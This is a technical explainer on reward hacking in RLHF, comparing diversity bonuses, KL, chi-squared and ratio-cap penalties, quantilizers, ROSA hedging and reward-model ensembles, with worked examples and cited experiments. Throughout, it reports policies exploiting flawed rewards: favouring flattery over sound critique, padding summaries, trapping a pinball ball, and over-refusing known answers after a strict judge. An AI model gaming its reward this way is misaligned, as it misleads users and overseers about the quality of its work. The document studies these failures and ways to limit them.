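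When two responses are nearly identical, the determinant is close to zero, and its logarithm is a huge negative number that outweighs the rewards. The researchers therefore add the identity matrix I, which has 1s along its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This also removes the anomaly in Mironov and Prokhorenkova's three-item example, where the determinant now falls from 6.39 to 6.37 as the two items become more similar. But it also weakens the penalty for repetition. When the researchers added only a tenth of the identity matrix, on one task diversity rose sharply and quality collapsed.

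A single score for the whole group would also make training noisy, because it would not show which responses contributed the variety. Each response instead receives credit for what the group would lose without it:

credit for response i = α ln[det(L + I) / det(L_−i + I)],

where L_−i is the similarity matrix without response i, and the I beside it is one row and column smaller. The paper proves that the logarithm lies between 0 and ln(1 + k). The true ceiling is lower. With embeddings of length 1, removing a response can at most halve the determinant, so the logarithm never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever the size of the group.

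In the business-plan group, with the same distances as before and α = 1, each flattering reply receives a diversity credit of 0.26 and the critique receives 0.42. The paper divides rewards by an empirical maximum. If that maximum is 3, each flattering reply's reward is 0.33 higher than the critique's, about twice the critique's 0.16 advantage in diversity credit. The critique would score higher overall only if α were above about 2.1. The experiments used α = 1 by default, so at that setting the bonus would not overcome a reward-model error of this size.

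### Curiosity bonuses

The preceding bonuses compare responses with one another. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward what is unfamiliar to a second, small network that they train alongside the policy. At each token, this network receives a representation of the text so far and of the chosen token, and predicts the representation of the text with that token added. Its error serves as a sign of novelty:

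reward at token t = usual reward + η × prediction error,

where η sets the strength of the bonus. As training makes a kind of text familiar, the small network predicts it better and the error shrinks. The policy earns the bonus only when its chosen token is not among the k most probable ones. In the experiments k was 1, so any token other than the likeliest could earn it.

In principle, this could make an exploit less rewarding over time. The first flattering replies would earn a novelty bonus and later ones would not, although the reward model would still overvalue them. But the researchers also standardise the errors within each response, so the bonus depends on how a token's error compares with those of other tokens in the response, and it does not shrink when errors fall overall. The bonus also goes to unlikely tokens, so a policy could earn it by rewording the same flattery.

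## When spreading probability limits the damage from a wrong reward

Among the methods that spread a policy's probability over more responses, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty have the best-developed theory of what happens when the reward is wrong. The theory models training as a game in which one player sets the policy's probabilities and an imagined opponent then changes the rewards, within set limits, to make the policy's average reward as low as possible.

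Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that a policy's reward plus its entropy equals the lowest average reward such an opponent can force on it, so maximising this sum maximises the worst case. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended this result to a wide class of penalties. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward alterations a KL penalty guards against.

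### The KL penalty as a worst case

Let δ(y) be the amount that the opponent subtracts from the reward of response y. A negative δ is an increase. For a KL penalty of weight β, the opponent may choose any alterations that satisfy

E_ref[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The exponential makes large reductions expensive. The opponent can afford one only by raising other rewards, and the cost is lower if the reduced response is rare under the reference policy.

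To find the most damage the opponent can do to a policy π, take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by exp(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Call the result q. The KL divergence of π from q cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

E_π[δ] ≤ β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β ln E_ref[exp(δ/β)].

The opponent's constraint makes the last term zero or less, so the average reduction is at most β times the KL divergence. The opponent reaches this limit by choosing δ(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which meets the constraint exactly because E_ref[exp(δ/β)] is then the sum of π's probabilities. The lowest average reward the opponent can force is therefore

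E_π[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the standard training objective.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the game with two options whose rewards are 2 and 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses each half the time and β = 1. The best policy then chooses the first option with probability 0.73. The opponent responds to this policy by lowering the first reward from 2 to 1.62 and raising the second from 1 to 1.62. Both options now have the same reward, so the policy could not do better by changing how often it chooses each. A policy that always chose the first option would get 2 under the original rewards, but the opponent could reduce that to 1.31.

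### A bound for an actual reward model

A reward model has fixed errors, and no opponent chooses them. But the inequality above holds for any δ, including the reward model's actual error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Substituting this error gives a bound on the average true reward:

true reward ≥ proxy reward − β × KL − β ln E_ref[exp(δ/β)].

The last term, the error term, does not depend on the policy. Standard RLHF therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward, even though training never observes the true reward.

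Consider a reward model with a single exploit. The reference policy produces it with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores it 3 although its true reward is −2, so the error is 5. Every other response has a true and a proxy reward of 0. At β = 1 the error term is

ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e⁵) ≈ 0.14.

The table shows the best policy for the standard objective as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty weight β | Error term | Probability of the exploit | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
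|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2% | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 29% | −1.40 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 99% | −2.00 | −1.99 |

The protection fails quite suddenly as β decreases. The exploit contributes 0.001 × exp(5/β) to the average inside the logarithm, and this exceeds 1 once β falls below about 0.72. The guarantee also depends on how rarely the reference policy produces the exploit. If the exploit were ten times rarer, β could fall to about 0.54 before its contribution exceeded 1. If it made up 20% of the reference policy's responses, the error term would already be 3.42 at β = 1.

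The bound holds for every policy, whether or not training has reached the best one. It also holds with any positive number in place of β, so a developer can choose the number that makes it tightest. For errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s under the reference policy, the tightest version is

true reward ≥ proxy reward − s × √(2 × KL).

At a KL divergence of 2, the true reward is at most two standard deviations below the proxy reward, and at 8 it is at most four below. These limits are the same however the policy reached that divergence, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did no better than stopping training earlier.

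The error term is hard to measure. A developer could estimate it by having people rate samples from the reference policy, but if the policy produces an exploit with probability 0.001, 100 samples would miss it about 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, that exploit accounts for almost the whole error term.

### Errors with heavy tails

The error term can be infinite. This happens for every β if the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare too slowly for exp(δ/β) to have a finite average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can then fail completely, because a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

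The proof moves a little probability to responses with very large errors. For example, suppose errors are independent of quality and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Now raise the total probability of responses with errors above some threshold t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Probability after the change | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
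| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The policy gains the same 15 points of proxy reward at smaller and smaller KL divergence, but its true reward does not improve. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, grows.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one counterexample, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The reward model makes normal errors with standard deviation 2, but only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then picks out these middling responses when their errors happen to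 be large and positive. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average quality as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling responses need smaller errors to reach the same proxy reward, but they are right that quality stops improving.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They then used a search method designed for attacking language models to find token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. However, the Llama model was so unlikely to produce this sequence that a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

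The search did not find the proof's exploits, which gain high reward with little KL divergence, in these models, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues infer that heavy tails probably did not cause the over-fitting that Gao and colleagues measured. A more likely cause is that high reward errors tend to occur in low-quality texts. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

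### The chi-squared penalty

Stronger limits on the policy can tolerate heavier tails. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y).

The chi-squared divergence penalises making rare responses more likely much more than the KL divergence does. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 adds about 0.46 to the KL divergence and 10 to the chi-squared divergence.

The corresponding bound uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The policy's average error minus the reference policy's is the sum of [π(y) − π_ref(y)] × [δ(y) − E_ref[δ]]. Dividing the first factor by √π_ref(y) and multiplying the second by it gives

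E_π[δ] ≤ E_ref[δ] + (standard deviation of δ under π_ref) × √χ².

The errors now need only a finite variance, a condition that the 1/x³ distribution meets.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same step to connect the penalty to their definition of a proxy. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of c under the reference policy, then

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/c) × [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) χ²)],

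where each gain is relative to the reference policy and each σ is a standard deviation under it. To maximise the right-hand side, developers would train on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − c²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, points out that this weight keeps the policy close to the reference policy when the correlation is weak. At a correlation of 0.9 the weight is 0.44 standard deviations of the proxy reward, and at 0.5 it is 0.87.

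The reference policy has a bound of zero, so the policy with the highest bound is never worse than the reference policy and cannot be hacking the reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But it may not be any better. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases where a better policy exists but no policy has a bound above zero. The weight also depends on c, which developers cannot calculate without knowing the true reward.

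In their language-model experiment, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, each at its best weight, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is small relative to the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a higher reward. The chi-squared results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

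What the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step hardly changed the distribution of doses, but over time it moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Neither penalty improved on the reference policy when it compared only doses, but both produced much better results when they also compared the situations the policies reached. For a chatbot that writes one response, the two comparisons are the same, but for an agent that acts over many turns, small changes in each action can likewise add up to large changes in the situations it reaches.

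### A cap on the probability ratio

The simplest limit requires that no response become more than C times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Let δ⁺ be the error where the reward model overvalues a response, and 0 elsewhere. The bound takes one line:

E_π[δ] ≤ Σ π(y) δ⁺(y) ≤ C × Σ π_ref(y) δ⁺(y) = C × E_ref[δ⁺].

The cap requires only that the average overvaluation be finite. If the chance of an overvaluation above x is 1/x², the variance is infinite and the chi-squared bound fails, but the average is 2, so the cap still works.

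Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that obeys such a cap, called a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most 10 times the reference distribution's when choosing from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1%. A quantilizer also has the highest proxy reward of any policy under the same cap, because it fills the best-scoring responses up to the cap first.

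Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because it selects from n draws and each draw produces the response with its reference probability. The clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't cap the total change, because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so changes can accumulate. Fifty increases of 20% would make a response about 9,100 times as likely.

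The next table compares the three limits for an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million and an error of 100.

| Limit on the policy | What the errors need | Highest probability of the exploit | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 1 | finite average of exp(δ/β) | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 1 | finite variance | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | finite average | 0.001% | 0.001 |

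The cap protects by far the best here, yet it leaves more room for ordinary improvement than the other two limits. A policy that keeps only the best 10% of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 9.

The guarantee depends on how the errors are distributed. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it disappears if we know only the average error and the reward model can be wrong by any amount in either direction. Large overestimates and underestimates could then cancel out in the average, while the quantilizer might select only the overestimates.

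Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball video game, using recorded human play as the reference. Policies trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three. In pinball, for instance, the policy trapped the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring. The quantilizers always had a better true score than these policies. But they clearly beat a policy that imitated all the human play only on the hopping robot, where they did so by imitating the top 1% of that play. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that policy. Staying close to human play seems to have prevented most of the damage, and selecting the best of that play seems to have added little.

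MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply. If a policy makes ten decisions in a row with a cap of 10 on each, it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. For the same reason, a cap on each token would do almost nothing to protect a whole response.

### Why an entropy bonus protects less for text

The entropy bonus has a weaker guarantee than the KL penalty. In Eysenbach and Levine's version of the game, the opponent's limit is a sum over all options, without reference probabilities:

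Σ exp(δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

No term in the sum can exceed 1, so δ can never be positive, which means the opponent can only raise rewards. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the worst case is that both options have a reward of 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that a guarantee that covers only increases is of little use when the concern is that the true reward is lower than the proxy.

They solve the problem by treating the entropy bonus as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. For N possible responses,

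entropy = ln N − KL(π ‖ uniform).

Training is the same in both versions because ln N is a constant. But the second version has an explicit reference distribution, and its guarantee also covers reductions. With the two options, it lowers the worst case from 2.31 to 1.62.

Choosing uniformly is reasonable when there are two options, but among texts it produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, ln N for a 500-token response is about 5,756. A policy that writes coherent text might have an entropy of 500, so its KL divergence from the uniform distribution would be more than 5,000. At β = 1, the bound would then be thousands of points below the proxy reward, unless the reward model greatly undervalued nearly all random text.

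A developer might reply that the KL penalty already keeps the text coherent and an entropy bonus only adds to it. The combination is equivalent to a single, stronger KL penalty towards a flattened reference policy. If the weights are β for the penalty and λ for the bonus, the combined weight is β + λ, and the new reference probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β + λ)).

Flattening shifts probability from common responses to rare ones, including rare exploits. Suppose the reference policy gives each of ten sound responses a probability of 9.99% and an exploit 0.1%, and the reward model scores the sound responses 0 and the exploit 5. The best policies are then as follows.

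| KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | none | 13% |

The entropy bonus helps, but adding the same weight to the KL penalty helps far more, because with the bonus the effective reference policy produces the exploit about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

### Evidence from control tasks

The experiments that support these theorems mostly involve simulated robots and similar control problems, where random actions are less nonsensical than random text. Husain and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pendulum after adding about 5 points to the reward of every state that scored −5 or less, which made bad positions look acceptable. When they measured the policy's performance on the original reward, some entropy was better than none, but an entropy weight of 1 hurt performance. In a second task, with a simulated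 running robot, a weight of 2.5 was also too high.

These results fit the theory, in which a stronger penalty protects against larger reward errors but keeps the policy closer to the reference distribution. With an entropy bonus, the policy approaches random action as the weight on the bonus grows. Developers can use the theorems to choose the weight only if they know how large the errors are.

Eysenbach and Levine tested policies on the worst-case reward from their own theorem in four robot control tasks. Only the policies trained with an entropy bonus did well. But this worst-case reward is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability, so its average is exactly the average original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the quantity that training with the bonus is meant to raise. The test confirms that training raised it, but is not evidence about the errors that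 real reward models make.

Their other experiments changed the environment, not the reward. They trained policies to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without entropy always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with entropy used several routes and often got past. Variety itself helped here because the obstacle blocked only some of the routes.

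The simple version of the theory also excludes an ordinary kind of reward model, one whose only fault is that it scores one exploit too high. The average of exp(δ/β) is then greater than 1 at any β, so the model's errors are outside the set that the opponent may choose from. The bound with the error term still applies, but the true reward it guarantees is lower than the standard objective by an amount that the developer does not know.

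### Limited concentration without variety

The KL, chi-squared and ratio limits restrict how far a policy can concentrate on responses that were rare under the reference policy, which is different from requiring varied responses. The earlier story example, in which the reward model scores the space adventure 3 although its true reward is 1, shows the difference.

| Policy | Drama | Detective | Space | Proxy reward | True reward | Entropy |
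|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Best KL penalty (β = 1.24) | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty (λ = 0.58) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.36 | 1.64 | 0.65 |
| Ratio cap of 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The chi-squared weight comes from applying Laidlaw and colleagues' formula to these stories, and it guarantees a true reward of at least 1.54. The policy with a cap of 2 has the highest true reward of the five, although it is about half as varied as the reference policy by entropy. It drops the drama, but it cannot make the space adventure more than twice as likely as it is under the reference policy. A cap of 10 gives no protection, because the reference policy writes space adventures 10% of the time, and ten times that is 100%. Other numbers could change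 the order of the policies. For instance, if dramas were the best stories, dropping them would lower the true reward.

A policy with no variety can still have a strong bound on its error. If the reference policy gives one answer half the time, a policy that always gives that answer has zero entropy, but its probability ratio to the reference is only 2, so its average error is at most twice the reference policy's average overvaluation.

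Conversely, a varied policy can have almost no guarantee. Suppose the reference policy flatters once in a thousand responses, using the hundred wordings from the business-plan example equally often. A policy that always flatters, also using the wordings equally, still has high entropy, but each wording is 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Any of the three limits could rule this policy out.

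## When uncertainty about the reward makes a varied policy the best one

Penalties on distance from the reference policy guard against any reward error within a set limit, likely or not. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) offer another argument for variety in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that varied behaviour is the rational response when developers are unsure about the reward.

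The argument for a varied policy has two premises. The first is that several reward functions fit what the developers know, and nobody can tell which is the true one. The second is that these candidate rewards favour different responses. If both hold, the policy should hedge by spreading its probability over responses that each do well under some candidate, rather than commit to one response.

Both premises are often true. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from language models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two of them were each used to select the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. The conclusion still needs a further premise.

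### Why uncertainty alone does not favour a mixture

Suppose a user asks for a one-line summary of a report. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that users want the main finding and a 20% chance that they want the main recommendation. Each kind of summary earns 1 if it is the kind users want and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives the finding with probability p, its expected reward is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

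This is 0.8 if the policy always gives the finding, 0.68 if it matches the developer's uncertainty by giving the finding 80% of the time, and 0.5 if it gives each half the time. With any number of responses and candidate rewards, always giving the best response is still optimal. Averaging the candidates gives each response a single expected reward, and no mixture beats the response with the highest one, as with any single reward. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) make the same point about exploration in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. An agent with no second try should take the action it currently believes is best.

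Mixing responses can make the result more predictable by reducing the variance of the reward model's error, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose a reward model overvalues each of ten responses by 2 points, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. For an even mixture of all ten, the reward model's error still averages 2, but its standard deviation is only 0.32, compared with 1 for a policy that always gives the same response.

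A developer who mainly wants to avoid the worst case has a reason to vary the responses, as in the adversarial game behind the entropy bonus, but doing so does not raise the expected reward.

### A payoff for the best of several responses

The expected reward itself can favour a mixture if only the best of several responses counts. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). Its main version samples n responses and one candidate reward R, and scores the set by its highest reward:

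objective = average over R and y₁, …, y_n of max[R(y₁), …, R(y_n)].

With two responses, the set contains the finding unless both draws miss it, which has probability (1 − p)². If α is the probability that users want the finding, the objective is

α[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − α)(1 − p²).

Its slope is 2α(1 − p) − 2(1 − α)p, which is zero at p = α. The best policy therefore gives each kind of summary with the probability that the developer assigns to that kind being the right one. The value of this policy is 1 − α(1 − α).

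| Probability of the two candidates | Value of always giving the likelier response | Best mixture | Value of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.84 |

Hedging gains much less when the developer is already fairly sure.

The result depends on both the uncertain reward and the best-of-n payoff. With a single known reward, always giving the best response already earns the highest possible score from every set. Nishimori and colleagues had the same idea earlier for game-playing agents and proposed the best-of-n objective in a 2022 preprint. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the score need not be the maximum. When the candidate rewards are equally likely and each favours a different response, an even mixture is best under any score that rises with each success, but by less each time.

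For larger sets, the best mixture follows the developer's probabilities less closely. With two candidates, the odds between the responses are

(α / (1 − α))^(1/(n − 1)).

When two candidate reward functions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy gives the responses they reward in a ratio of 4 to 1 if two responses are sampled, 2 to 1 if three are sampled and 1.2 to 1 if eight are sampled. The best policy may also ignore an unlikely candidate. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two samples, it gives the responses rewarded by the first two in a ratio of 2 to 1 and never gives the one rewarded by the third. These results assume that each candidate gives 1 to a single response and 0 to all others, which is much simpler than the scores of real reward models.

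### How ROSA assigns credit

For each candidate reward, a response's credit is the highest score in the group minus the highest score among the other responses. ROSA averages these credits over the candidate rewards, weighting each by its probability, and uses the result in place of the advantage.

The earlier example had five answers about the business plan: three paraphrases of the same flattery, a sound critique and an off-topic reply. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, one with probability 0.8 that overvalues flattery and one with probability 0.2 that does not.

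| | Flattery (each of three) | Critique | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate with probability 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Candidate with probability 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average reward | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary advantage | +0.44 | +0.04 | −1.36 |
| ROSA credit | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the more likely candidate, removing one flattering reply leaves two others with the same score, so none of the three earns credit. The critique earns 2 points under the other candidate, which count for 0.4 after weighting by that candidate's probability. ROSA therefore reinforces only the critique. It does so without measuring how much the responses differ, unlike diversity bonuses, which GX-Chen and colleagues object can rank a varied but worse policy above a better one. ROSA would reinforce an exploit in the same way if the less likely candidate favoured it.

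Credit disappears once two responses in the group tie for the highest score, so large groups can slow learning. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer than twice as many responses as there are candidates. They also offer a smoother version, ROSA+Softmax, which gives some credit to more than one good response.

In one of their experiments, a small model wrote sequences of numbers for two opposed rewards. The first reward was +1 if every number matched the prompt in being odd or even, and −1 if none did. The second reward had the signs reversed. The two rewards therefore averaged to zero for every response, and the model learned nothing from standard training. Policies trained with ROSA satisfied a given reward about half the time with one sample and nearly always with several. The rewards conflicted by design, as when users want different things, and neither was mistaken.

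### The experiment with eight judges

GX-Chen and colleagues tested mistaken rewards by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each problem had eight judges, each of which gave a reward of 1 to a response that matched its own target answer. Either 6, 3 or 1 of the eight targets were correct, and the policy was not told which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than standard training on the average reward. It also beat two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other their mean minus their standard deviation.

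The researchers then tested a ROSA-trained model on problems from the 2025 AIME without further training. It was more likely than the models trained in other ways to solve a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k).

The comparison put the pessimistic methods at a disadvantage. A response has one final answer, so it cannot match both a correct target and a wrong one. Every panel contained both, so the lowest reward was always 0 and provided no training signal. The other pessimistic method subtracts the standard deviation of the rewards from their mean. It gives a correct answer about 0.32 when six judges are right, but −0.11 when three are and −0.21 when only one is. An answer that no judge accepts gets 0, so in the two noisier settings it scored higher than a correct answer. In general, when rewards are 0 or 1, this method gives a negative score to any answer accepted by at least one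 judge but fewer than half.

The comparison with standard training is more informative, but how much hedging should help depends on whether the wrong judges agree with one another. The next table shows how often the theoretically best policy answers correctly, assuming that it can produce every judge's target and that ROSA uses groups of eight.

| Correct judges | Average reward, wrong judges all differ | ROSA, wrong judges all differ | Average reward, wrong judges agree | ROSA, wrong judges agree |
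|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 100% | 44% | 100% | 54% |
| 3 of 8 | 100% | 27% | 0% | 48% |
| 1 of 8 | tie among all eight | 12.5% | 0% | 43% |

When the wrong judges all favor different answers, three correct judges are enough to outvote any wrong answer, so hedging lowers accuracy on a single attempt. But if five wrong judges agree, training on the average reward teaches the policy to give their answer, while ROSA still gives the correct one about half the time.

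Trained models rarely reach these theoretical policies, partly because they cannot predict a judge's target on a new problem unless the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026) examined this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs on factual questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy learned that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. If the wrong targets on MATH had no pattern, they probably weakened the training signal more than they taught wrong mathematics.

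The better pass@k on AIME could also come from scoring each set of responses by its best member. This rewards a policy for solving a problem at least once, which is what pass@k measures, even when the reward is certain. The comparison did not include a policy trained for the best of n under the judges' average reward, which would have separated this effect from the effect of hedging.

### Someone has to choose the good response

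The best-of-n payoff requires someone or something to identify the best response in the set. A user who sees several drafts may be able to do this, as may a program that runs tests on code. If an assistant sends one reply drawn at random, its expected reward is the ordinary average. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, ROSA's best policy for two responses then has an expected reward of 0.68 instead of 0.84.

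If the chooser is unreliable and picks the right summary with probability q whenever the pair contains one of each kind, the value is 0.52 + 0.32q. This exceeds the 0.8 from always giving the finding only if q is above 0.875. A mixture that gives the finding more often can help at a slightly lower q, but no mixture helps if q is 0.8 or less, so the chooser has to know more than the developer did during training.

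*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how quickly the benefit disappears. A small model answered 512 GSM8K problems 32 times each, and a program chose one answer per problem. The researchers then reversed some of the program's verdicts at random.

| Method of choosing from 32 answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Perfect check | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
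| Most common answer, with no check | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| Any one answer | 20.9% |

Reversing one in ten of the check's verdicts removed almost half of the gain over a single answer. So many attempts include many wrong answers that a faulty check could accept.

Drawing more samples does not make up for a flawed score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the success rate of picking the highest-scoring response approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest scores. If 1% of a policy's responses are correct, 3% are exploits, and both kinds get the top score, the success rate approaches 25%. A reward model that over-values an exploit during training will also pick it from a varied set of responses, so choosing well requires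 information that the reward model lacks.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Hedging also fails if no candidate reward correctly scores the response that matters. Developers would probably take their candidates from a reward ensemble, whose members can share errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and found that varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the seed for the later training on comparisons. When they chose summaries by an ensemble's average score, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3% of the time when only the later seeds differed. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average.

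But policies trained on the better kind of ensemble still exploited errors that its members shared. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original. A policy trained to summarise news accurately learned to write very short summaries with few numbers, which gave it less to get wrong. The researchers suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline cases, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are unlike their training data.

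If every candidate reward favours lists, a policy that hedges across the candidates will still write lists. Its responses may vary in topic or style, because the candidates differ on those, but they will all share the list format that exploits the reward.

The amount of overlap determines how much an ensemble can help. If J reward models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

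J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), proves the matching result for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the best one for the reward models' shared view, including any shared bias.

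Comparing the scores within an ensemble of reward models cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) give a short proof in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 3. Its true reward could be 3, or it could be 1 with every model scoring 2 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires information beyond the scores.

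Yue and Vance show how a shared error can spread during training. They rewarded models for answering a question correctly or saying "I don't know" when unsure, and used another language model as the judge. One model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on questions it had not trained on, and it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly.

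Taking a majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and policies trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Hedging across the five judges could have helped only if at least one of them accepted these answers, but when one of four judges wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

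### Hedging or pessimism

The more common way to handle uncertainty is pessimism, which lowers a response's reward when reward models disagree about it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two rules for doing this, which are to take the lowest score or to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. GX-Chen and colleagues adapted both rules for their comparison.

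Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the reward models' scores r. A large β gives the mean and a very small β gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 2, but the pessimistic reward at β = 1 is −0.42. The variance rule is less reliable for such lopsided scores. At β = 0.25 it gives −6, lower than any of the ten scores, whereas the exact formula gives −1.60.

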